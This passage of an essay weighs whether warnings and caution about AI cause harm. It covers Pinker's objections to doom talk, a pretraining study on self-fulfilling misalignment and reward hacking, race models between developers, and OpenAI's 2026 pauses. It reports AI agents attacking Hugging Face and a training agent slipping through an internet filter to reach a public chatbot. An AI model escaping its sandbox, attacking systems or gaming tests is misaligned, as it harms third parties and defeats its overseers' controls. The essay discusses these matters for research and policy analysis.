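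Other writers doubt that people have to choose between short-term and long-term risks. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one such connection, arguing that the harm AI already does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-generated false news stops governments from cooperating during a pandemic, work against false news also reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

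The near and distant dangers probably overlap most clearly in computer security. Limiting what an AI agent can access would help protect against the kind of break-in that concerns Korman and would also make a takeover harder. Korman could still be right about a company whose staff think so much about superintelligence that they neglect ordinary passwords and permissions. But worry about the distant danger can also draw attention to the near one. When Amodei called for a slowdown, one of his two reasons was an attack by AI agents on computer systems.

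### Despair

Pinker calls fatalism the greatest of the three dangers. He asks why people who decide that humanity is finished would give up fossil fuels or urge governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. His main evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who believed that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, because the future looked so grim, people had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

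That majority means little unless we know how many of the other respondents agreed too. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who conducted the survey in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, reported that about half of all respondents agreed with the statement, and that almost 80% agreed that people must transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. At least about 30% must therefore have agreed with both, which means that many of the people Pinker describes as giving up also said they wanted drastic change.

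The survey also can't show that a belief in collapse makes people withdraw. Losing a job or falling ill may make people both gloomy about the world and more likely to turn to their families. The survey didn't measure what people did, and someone who looks after the people they love may still vote, protest or give money. It was also about the end of a way of life from any cause, and it took place ten years before extinction by AI became a common subject in the news.

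Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, argues in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that Pinker takes at least two quotations completely out of context in the chapter on which the essay is based. Torres also argues that Pinker spends much of the chapter disputing positions nobody holds.

The fatalism argument also needs a premise that Pinker doesn't state, which is that worried people believe nothing can be done. In the expected-cost test, a higher probability of disaster makes a precaution more worthwhile, and a precaution becomes pointless only when its effectiveness is close to zero. Someone who thinks extinction is possible, fairly likely and avoidable therefore has good reason to act. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) treats these beliefs separately. It uses the term "existential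 mood" for a public mood that depends on how people answer a set of questions, including whether human extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether it could happen soon and whether it is inevitable in the long run.

Frightened people may stop listening. Psychologists have studied this with fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, such as pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, with over 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

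This is evidence against a general rule that alarm paralyses people, but most of those messages concerned dangers that individuals could do something about, by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. Someone who sees a television interview about extinction by AI can't do anything comparable. If the effect depends on having something useful to do, warnings about AI may well be less motivating than warnings about cigarettes.

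The available evidence on AI doesn't show much paralysis among experts. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% said that AI safety research should have a higher priority. Supporting more research doesn't mean doing it, and the survey can't show whether one belief led to the other. But the answers don't suggest a profession that thinks nothing can help. The 1,386 employees who asked for government support in preparing a slowdown hadn't given up either.

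Despair weakens the response to a danger only if it affects people who would otherwise have acted. Suppose a warning reaches 1,000 people, of whom 50 were already trying to reduce the danger. If 10 of the 50 give up and 20 of the other 950 join in, 10 more people are working on the problem than before. Hundreds of others may feel worse, but this doesn't change what anyone does about the danger.

The distress that such warnings cause is also a harm. Pinker quotes Elin Kelsey, who writes about communicating environmental problems, as saying that a quarter of Australian children believe the world will end before they grow up. He also cites polls in which 15% of people worldwide, and between a quarter and a third of Americans, expect the world to end in their lifetime. He says that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, which concedes too much to the people he criticises. Even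 a true warning can upset people for no benefit, and telling a class of seven-year-olds that the planet is ruined won't reduce any risk. The distress is a reason to choose the audience and wording carefully, but it matters less when the warning is for legislators or engineers, who can act on it.

### False alarms that provoke disaster

Pinker's examples of false alarms that led to catastrophe come from war. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Pinker says this fear set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s.

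Fear of a missile gap probably did speed up American plans, but it can't explain the whole arms race. Both countries had been building nuclear weapons since the 1940s. In September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still installed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years. Other motives must have kept the programme going once officials knew the gap did not exist.

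The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a better example. President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. The invasion led to a long war with a very large number of deaths, and nobody found a nuclear weapons programme. Like the strong precautionary principle, Bush's reasoning ignored the harm that the precaution itself might do. Before the invasion, international inspectors in Iraq had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States could have learned more by letting them continue.

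Pinker adds that the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly to keep the option of using them against other supposed existential threats, such as biological terrorism and cyberattacks. This is worrying if true, but China is an exception, as it has had a no-first-use policy since 1964.

In the missile gap and Iraq cases, the frightened government acted against an enemy by building weapons or invading. A rule that makes a company test a model before releasing it doesn't threaten anyone in that way. The examples are therefore better evidence against fear of a rival than against fear of a technology. Some warnings about AI involve a rival, such as the warning that China will build superintelligence first, and Pinker's examples give some reason to be particularly suspicious of those.

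Pinker's own list of successes shows that alarm can also help. He credits the world with ending most atmospheric nuclear tests, protecting the ozone layer and cutting nuclear arsenals by 85%. Scientists and campaigners had frightened people about fallout, skin cancer and nuclear war, and governments acted partly because the public was afraid. Looking only at harmful cases such as Iraq and the missile gap, or only at successes such as the ozone layer, would give a misleading picture of how dangerous fear is.

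### Whether worry helped to found the AI companies

Fear of AI may have been self-fulfilling in a way that Pinker's essay doesn't mention. People who feared what powerful models might do founded some of the companies now building the most powerful ones. Altman wrote early in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and at the end of that year he helped found OpenAI. In 2021 Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic, a company meant to put safety first. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

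Alexander points out that the leaders of AI companies gave exactly the same warnings they give now before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is a good answer to the theory he wants to refute, that the companies call their products dangerous to raise their share prices, distract from present harms or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Though that is not what he is arguing, it is also further evidence that worry about AI helped to create the companies, because it shows that the worry came first.

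It is much harder to say how much difference the worry made. Google was already doing leading AI research, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. People who believe AI will be enormously powerful also tend to be excited about it, so some of the founders might have started AI companies even if they hadn't been afraid. If powerful AI would have arrived only a few months later without them, the harm from their worry is small, and their companies' safety research may outweigh it. If they brought it forward by many years, this is the strongest case of worry helping to cause what people feared.

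People who built AI because they feared it also had to believe that somebody else would build it anyway and that they themselves would be more careful. This is the reasoning behind racing between developers. Worry alone wasn't enough, since many people were just as frightened and decided to have no part in it.

A person can think AI is extremely dangerous and still think that some ways of raising the alarm do more harm than good. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander criticised "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy in which people concentrate on getting AI developers to stop regardless of what their competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that public warnings by people who quit the leading companies obviously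 work. He adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it seems, since Alexander still supports a global pause.

### Training AI on text about dangerous AI

Warnings about AI might also make it more dangerous by becoming part of its training data. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. This text includes stories about murderous robots and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model trained on them could learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when someone addresses it as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

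Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns.

1. They trained one version on ordinary web text.
2. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with text about evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter caught about 9% of the pretraining documents.
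3. They trained a third on ordinary text plus artificial documents in which an AI does the wrong thing in a high-stakes situation. These made up about 1% of the total.
4. The last version got the same amount of extra text, but in its documents the AI does the right thing.

They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues kept the rest separate to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents had not covered.

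| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Text about AI filtered out** | 31% | 22% |
| **Extra text about misaligned AI** | 51% | 40% |
| **Extra text about aligned AI** | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows support the claim that warnings cause harm, since the model trained on little text about AI made fewer bad choices. But the filter removed fiction and everyday discussion of AI as well as serious warnings, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

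The third row is weaker support than it may seem. Thousands of documents about each situation, all showing an AI that chose wrongly, raised the rate by only six percentage points. A model that picked at random would score 50%. The extra text made no difference in situations the documents did not cover.

Before releasing a model, companies train it further to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the one trained on extra text about misaligned AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They tentatively suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that was exposed to it early. In some variants, they added the extra text late in pretraining instead of spreading it throughout, and the harmful effect survived the further training. Developers therefore have reason to check the text they use late in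 pretraining.

Adding good examples helped more, and the benefit lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fully trained model whose training included text about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding good examples worked about as well alone as it did combined with filtering. The good examples lowered average scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

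These results are a poor argument for silence about AI risk. A developer can apparently counteract the warnings by adding other text, so nobody has to stop writing them. Many of the helpful documents also describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, and writing them requires thinking about what a dangerous AI might do.

Tice and colleagues point out that their models were too small to carry out complicated plans, that choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world, and that leading companies use more elaborate safety training. The effect could be larger or smaller in the most capable models. Hu and colleagues found a similar effect in an earlier experiment at Anthropic in 2025. A model trained on documents describing reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task, did more of it, even though the documents contained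 no demonstrations. Further training removed the most serious cases.

### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

The charge that worry does harm was part of a public quarrel in autumn 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. He accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks on people who worry about AI, including claims that they are paranoid and that their beliefs are insensitive to those who care about near-term risks. The claim about insensitivity is a moral form of the distraction argument, since it is a criticism of people's priorities and leaves open whether their warnings reduce anyone's attention to other harms.

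Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates reward clever retorts over truth. He denied attacking anyone personally and apologised for any offence, but repeated that most AI doom scenarios were preposterous. Quillette published his letter under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

Alexander's reply in October was mainly about whether AI will surpass people. He noted that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and that later models overcame them easily. This bears indirectly on the harms of worry, because if AI is going to surpass people and nobody knows how to control it, then extinction is part of the real danger and warning about it isn't a distraction.

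In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in November. He distinguished AI safety from AI doom, and his example of doom was the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Alexander helped write that scenario and has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

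Alexander and Pinker may not be far apart on policy. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. If so, the practical question about worry is whether talk of extinction makes good regulation more likely than talk of smaller disasters would. Talk of extinction might win support by making the stakes seem higher, or lose it by making every safety proposal sound like science fiction.

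Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving some people a warning about extinction, others a warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks and the rest no warning, then asking all of them about the same bill or inviting them to write to a legislator. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worried about, which is a useful start, but Pinker and Alexander make claims about what people will do.

### Worrying about worry

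The claim that doom-mongering endangers humanity is itself a warning, so Pinker's three objections apply to it too. Essays about the harm done by doomsayers take up attention that could go to climate change or nuclear war; Pinker's November reply, for example, takes 52 minutes to read. Hearing that the public is so frightened that it may stop trying to solve its problems can discourage people. A false alarm about doomsayers could also be dangerous if it led officials to dismiss everyone who reports a serious fault as a hysteric, and so to ignore a true report.

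The harm is also fairly speculative. The evidence that worry leads to disaster consists largely of a survey that can't show cause and effect, two historical cases that also had other causes, and experiments on small models. Anyone who demands proof before acting on warnings about AI should apply the same standard to warnings about worry.

This doesn't make the charge self-contradictory. An office manager can reasonably warn staff that frequent false fire alarms will lead them to ignore a real one, even though the warning is itself a kind of alarm. The warning is justified if false alarms are common, people are starting to ignore them, and they can be reduced without disconnecting the detectors. Pinker makes a similar point when he says that a sober look at threats is a call to set priorities, not to be complacent.

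The comparison rules out the stronger claim that people should not raise alarms about technology because alarms do harm. If that were right, the manager should not give a warning either. If some warnings are worth the harm they do, people have to apply the expected-cost test to each one, counting any harm it leads people to do. Pinker objects when people attach numbers to the chance of an AI catastrophe, but he has not said how likely he thinks worry about AI is to cause a disaster, or how large that disaster would be.

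## What would have happened without the caution

Every version of the argument against caution compares the real world with an unobserved one in which the same technology arrived sooner and did all the good people expected of it. Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate for Golden Rice and Newton's warning about an AI slowdown both depend on such a comparison. But accidents would have happened in the imagined world too, and competitors might have built the technology whatever a cautious company or country decided.

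### Postponed or lost

Suppose a treatment would save 10,000 people a year for the next century. A permanent ban would cause a million deaths. A rule that delays the treatment by a year would cause 10,000, or 1% as many, because patients from the second year on would still get it.

Those 10,000 deaths are still permanent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes the gains that people forgo by delaying AI as "recoverable and finite". They are finite, and a society can recover them, since its income in 2041 may be what it would otherwise have been in 2040, but the people who died in between have lost everything the technology could have given them. How bad a delay looks therefore depends on whether one considers its effect on people alive now or on humanity over the long run, a choice that matters greatly in Bostrom's models of when to build superintelligence.

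A delayed benefit is lost when the opportunity for it passes. A vaccine that arrives after the pandemic saves hardly anyone. A drug's patent normally runs from the date of filing, so longer trials leave fewer years of protected sales, and a company may decide the drug is no longer worth developing. Some of the drugs missing from Peltzman's count were probably abandoned for this reason. A country that builds a coal plant instead of a reactor may burn coal in it for 40 years, even if it changes its mind about reactors after five.

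Delaying a technology can also delay its benefits by less than the full length of the delay. If a hospital needs two years to put its records in order before it can use any diagnostic software, its patients lose nothing when the software comes a year late. This is true only when the steps can happen at the same time. A delay in drug discovery also delays the clinical trials, however slow they are, since nobody can start a trial until there is a drug to test.

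Developers might also regain some of the time lost to a pause in training AI. Chip factories would presumably keep running, so developers would have more computing power when the pause ended. Catching up would bring the cures forward again, but it would also make the next jump in capability more sudden, and the pause was partly meant to avoid sudden jumps.

### What waiting can teach

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how a society should decide whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a canyon. If it builds the dam, it can't get the canyon back, but if it waits, it can still build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that a society that expects to learn more about what the canyon is worth should be more reluctant to build now than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests, even if it isn't averse to risk. The value of waiting is what the society gains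 by keeping the choice open.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if people adopt it now and 90 if they adopt it next year. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 500 instead. The expected values are:

- acting now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40;
- waiting, if the year reveals whether the technology is dangerous: 0.9 × 90 = 81;
- waiting, if the year reveals nothing: 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31.

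Waiting a year for research is a mistake if nobody learns anything from it, but a chance of just over 18% that the research would expose the danger is enough to make waiting better than acting.

Now suppose people could repair the damage for 20. Acting now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is more than waiting is worth even if the research is certain to succeed. Thierer's case for trial and error fits technologies like this one. Waiting has special value because people who wait can still change course if they learn of the danger, so "irreversible" here has to mean that a choice removes that option. The 10 units lost by waiting may consist of deaths, which nobody can undo, but the sum already includes them.

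Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that expecting science to improve is not always a reason to be more careful now. They studied pollution that accumulates and whose harm scientists will understand better later. Scientists may find that the pollution is worse than people thought, which is a reason to emit less now. But better science will also let people respond more precisely later, so they can take more risk in the meantime. For a common family of preferences, the first effect is larger only if people's prudence (how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk.

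Economists who apply this reasoning to AI disagree about how society would learn of its harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that society learns about them over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and recommend adopting it gradually. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can even be a reason for slower adoption. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), calls learning without use "lab learning" and assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. In that case, society learns nothing by waiting, and adopting AI quickly may be the best way to find out whether to keep it.

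In a simple example, AI brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 a year. The table gives the highest probability of harm at which a government should adopt AI in the first year. It assumes that a year of full use (or, in the second row, a year of research) reveals whether AI is harmful.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
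| **Only use reveals the harm** | 40% | Fully up to 14%, partly up to 29% |
| **Research reveals the harm** | 25% | 14% |

The 40% comes from adding the two years. If *μ* is the probability of harm, the first year is worth 1 − 4*μ*. The government then keeps the AI only if it proved harmless, so the second year is worth 1 − *μ*, and the total of 2 − 5*μ* is positive when *μ* is below 40%. (The condition printed in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error and would put the limit at 67%.)

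If the probability of harm is 30% and adoption is reversible, a government that can learn about the harm only from use should go ahead, while one that can learn from research should wait a year. This holds even if the two governments agree about the value of AI and the size of the danger. Research can reveal only some of AI's harms in advance. The AI Security Institute can measure a model's hacking ability in a simulated network, but nobody can find out in a laboratory what AI will do to employment.

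Gans focuses mainly on harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and he treats catastrophe as a worry about later systems. The same arithmetic gives much weaker support for fast adoption when the harm is enormous and permanent. If the damage in the example were 1,000 instead of 4, a government that could not reverse adoption should adopt fully only if the probability of harm was below 0.05%, and not at all if it was above about 0.12%.

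Regulators can also let people use a technology on a small scale and watch what happens. Kaivanto's model has three policies, which he calls red, amber and green. Under amber, the regulator waits and monitors. His example is a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited number of people, which keeps the possible loss small while everyone learns. In a later revision, Kaivanto adds that sandboxes are poorly suited to general-purpose AI models, because nobody can credibly list the losses from wrongly approving a system that people might use for almost anything.

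The amber range also depends on trust. Someone who thinks that scientists can't tell dangerous AI from safe AI has no reason to wait for their results, and will want to either block the technology or allow it, depending on which mistake seems worse. Kaivanto suggests that this is one way societies become polarised over new technology.

### What OpenAI learned from its pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. It explained the first pause in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold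 for longer while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

During this time OpenAI's engineers isolated training systems from the internet and extended automatic monitoring to many more of them. If the monitors flag a serious problem, staff must pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

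On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot on the internet, though OpenAI had meant it to search only an offline copy of the web. It got out through a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and attacked its own system in further tests. It resumed in early October and now gives frontier models no internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

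The September incident supports Gans's argument, because a summer of security work had missed the gap and a model in use found it. But the model was still in training and had no customers, so OpenAI learned about the gap from small-scale use, with little harm to anyone. The argument for the pauses is that they gave engineers time to act on what they had learned before starting anything bigger. Nobody can say how many other gaps the August work had closed, since a gap that engineers close in time causes no incident.

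### When an accident sets a technology back

Even people who want to speed up a technology sometimes have reason to be careful, because a bad accident can delay it by more than the precaution would. Suppose an accident would set a technology back ten years, and a precaution lowers the chance of one from 20% to 5%. The precaution prevents 18 months of delay on average, so it speeds the technology up if it takes less time than that.

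Nuclear power is the usual example. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and caused no proven deaths, but American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. The 2011 accident at Fukushima led to shutdowns in Japan and Germany.

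The American case is weaker than it looks, because reactor orders had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and reactors were costing far more than planned. France opened dozens of reactors in the 1980s, both before and after Chernobyl. Accidents seem to do the most damage to a technology that is already expensive or unpopular, and much less where a government is determined to have it.

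Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that going full speed ahead on nuclear power might have meant "one or two more Chernobyls" but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. The comparison of deaths is persuasive, but the argument assumes that voters would have let reactor construction continue after a second and third Chernobyl. The Italian, German and Japanese reactions to a single accident, whether distant or local, make that doubtful.

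Gene therapy suffered a similar setback. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and controlled a mild form of an inherited liver disease with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died four days after researchers injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. The FDA found that they had treated him although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. It stopped the trials at the university's gene therapy institute, and investors and young scientists avoided the field for years. In 2003, after children in a French trial developed leukaemia, the FDA halted more than two dozen American trials as well. It didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

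The researchers could have kept Gelsinger out of the trial by following the trial's own rules, which would have delayed them very little. That precaution would probably have saved his life and some years of progress. But the backlash does not account for all 18 years, because the viruses of 1999 were not good enough, and scientists would have needed time to find better ones even if no one had died. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, spent the following years looking for safer viruses. One that his laboratory found now carries a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that in its worst form used to kill most children who had it before the age of two.

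Thalidomide may be the most important case, because critics of the FDA often begin their account after it. If Peltzman is right that the 1962 law deprived Americans of 25 new drugs a year, that loss was one consequence of the careless testing of thalidomide.

A critic can answer that the backlash is itself caution, and that the public should learn not to overreact. That is fair, and it means nobody should count the same deaths twice, as a harm of both the accident and the excessive caution after it. But regulators have to plan for how the public is likely to react. If they expect voters to close every reactor after a meltdown, preventing the meltdown does more good than just saving the people it would kill directly.

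### Whether somebody else would have built it

If a company holds back a technology for a year but a rival releases the same technology after three months, patients go without it for only three months. The delay also prevents little harm, because the rival's product carries the same danger. Both *C* and *e* are therefore smaller in the expected-cost test.

People who oppose slowing AI often argue both that patients would die waiting for cures and that a delay would be pointless because China would go ahead regardless. These claims weaken each other, because if China soon built the same systems and shared or sold the cures, patients would not wait long. The claims are compatible only if China would keep the benefits to itself or would take much longer to produce cures than dangers.

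Tan argues that fear of catastrophe won't stop a race of this kind. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the expense of building the system, *π* the probability that it is safe and *D* the loss that a catastrophe would cause each competitor. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected results are:

- for the developer who deploys first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*;
- for the one who comes second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

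The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a developer comes first or second, so the difference between the two payoffs is *πV* − *I*, whatever the size of the loss *D*. If the prize *V* is 100, the expense *I* is 10, the chance of safety *π* is 80% and *D* is 1,000, coming first is worth −130 and coming second −200. A rational developer would rather be first, although deploying makes everyone worse off. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

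But neither developer has to deploy. If both wait, each gets zero, which is far better than −130, and a developer who was sure the other would wait would have no reason to deploy first. The size of the catastrophe makes no difference only to a developer who assumes that its rival will deploy. Tan makes this assumption, since the model describes a race already under way. He cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the competitors choose before the race begins, and a large enough danger can make restraint stable. So Tan shows that a developer who believes somebody else will build the technology will race, however bad it expects the catastrophe to be, but he doesn't show that this belief is true.

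Developers' confidence in their own systems makes the problem worse by strengthening the incentive to go first. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%, going first seems to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, this adds 100 to the advantage of going first, and a larger catastrophe would add more. People who founded AI companies because they were afraid of AI reasoned this way.

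Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work unless the rewards change. One remedy is to make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, since only whoever goes first would lose it. The other is to share the prize. If the two developers in the example split it equally, coming first is worth 10 less than coming second, because the winner has paid for the system and gains nothing extra.

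In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two companies keep improving a technology, and each improvement adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, so it gives up only further progress. Each company wants to continue as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. Once the added risk is larger, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

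If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop. Past a certain point, a company racing alone would no longer find it worthwhile to continue, so each knows that if it stops, the other will too. They still stop later than they would under a binding agreement, because each counts business taken from the other as a gain.

Slow detection and distrust can keep companies from stopping a race together. Fudenberg and Koh give an extreme example in which, taking their unit of time as a year, another year of racing has a 63% chance of bringing disaster. Each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all. If it takes two and a half years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the companies can still stop together. If it takes one year, they can't, and they race until disaster. If it takes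 six months, they can stop together again.

Better monitoring can make things worse. When news travels slowly, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped means years of extra danger, so a company may as well stop on the agreed date and hope the rival does too. When news travels somewhat faster, each company is tempted to carry on until the proof arrives, and if both do that, neither stops. Stopping first and expecting the other to follow is safe only when news is very fast. Inspections that speed up the news only somewhat might therefore do more harm than no inspections, although the numbers are only illustrative.

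Fudenberg and Koh call a company that never stops "crazy", but a sane company would also never stop if it thought the risk was small. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how large the risk is, so the distrust in their model may be common even among people who think well of each other.

Company leaders describe their situation much as Fudenberg and Koh do. When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, the heads of the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) names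 Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who agreed with Amodei.

Such statements may build some trust, but a company can make them without changing what it does. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list several obstacles to a joint slowdown: competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. They also report that OpenAI had put off selling its shares to the public that year while it worked on safety, which is at least a sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the part of Amodei's plan that would help most is his proposal to speed up detection by having AI companies give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but their commitments don't cover Chinese companies.

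OpenAI's own two pauses don't fit Tan's pessimism very well, since neither depended on a rival stopping. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race on its own, yet the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause and helped to persuade Amodei that everyone should slow down. A possible reason, under Tan's model, is that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, so much of the embarrassment and legal risk fell on OpenAI alone. A loss that only one competitor bears doesn't cancel out as a shared loss would.

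But these pauses lasted about two weeks each, and by November OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in public use. A company can pause for two weeks without losing a race, so these cases don't show whether one would pause for a year, and so far none has. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that stopping is permanent. They expect that if companies could start again at any time, the threat to resume could either enforce an early stop or keep the race going.

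### Bets that nobody can repeat

The argument against caution usually treats new technologies as gambles that mostly pay off. Aaronson blames campaigners against nuclear power for an "ever-greater reliance on fossil fuels" and so for much of today's climate crisis. France, which has got around 70% of its electricity from reactors for decades, shows that other countries could have burned much less coal. But Aaronson exaggerates the campaigners' share of the blame, because they were only partly responsible for the collapse in American reactor orders, and generating electricity accounts for less than half of the world's carbon emissions.

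Alexander accepts the example and thinks the same thing has happened with ethics boards that hold up medical research and planning reviews that block new homes. The first of his two reasons for treating AI differently is that people may judge a technology by its own features and not just by the record of others. If Osama bin Laden were opening a laboratory to make a supervirus, nobody would cite the harm done by past restrictions on research as a reason to let him continue. A faulty reactor breaks down in a fairly predictable way, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

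Alexander concedes that opponents of every technology have a story about why theirs is special. His second reason comes from gambling. A gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet double or nothing on one coin flip a day, guessing right 75% of the time. Each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average, so staking everything every day gives the highest average result. After five days the average is about $7,600, but there is a 76% chance of having nothing left. Under the Kelly rule, which makes money grow fastest in the long run, the gambler would stake half of the remaining money each time. The table shows what happens to a gambler who wins 30 bets out of 40.

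| Share of money staked each time | Money at the end |
|---|---|
| **10%** | $6,100 |
| **50%** | $187,000 |
| **90%** | $23 |
| **100%** | Nothing |

Alexander thinks society should bet on science and technology whenever it risks much less than everything, because the gains will far outweigh the occasional Chernobyl or thalidomide. A technology that could destroy the world puts everything at risk. If humanity tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people would die in accidents and everyone else would be rich and safe. If it tried ten like AI at the same odds, its chance of surviving would be 1 in 1,024.

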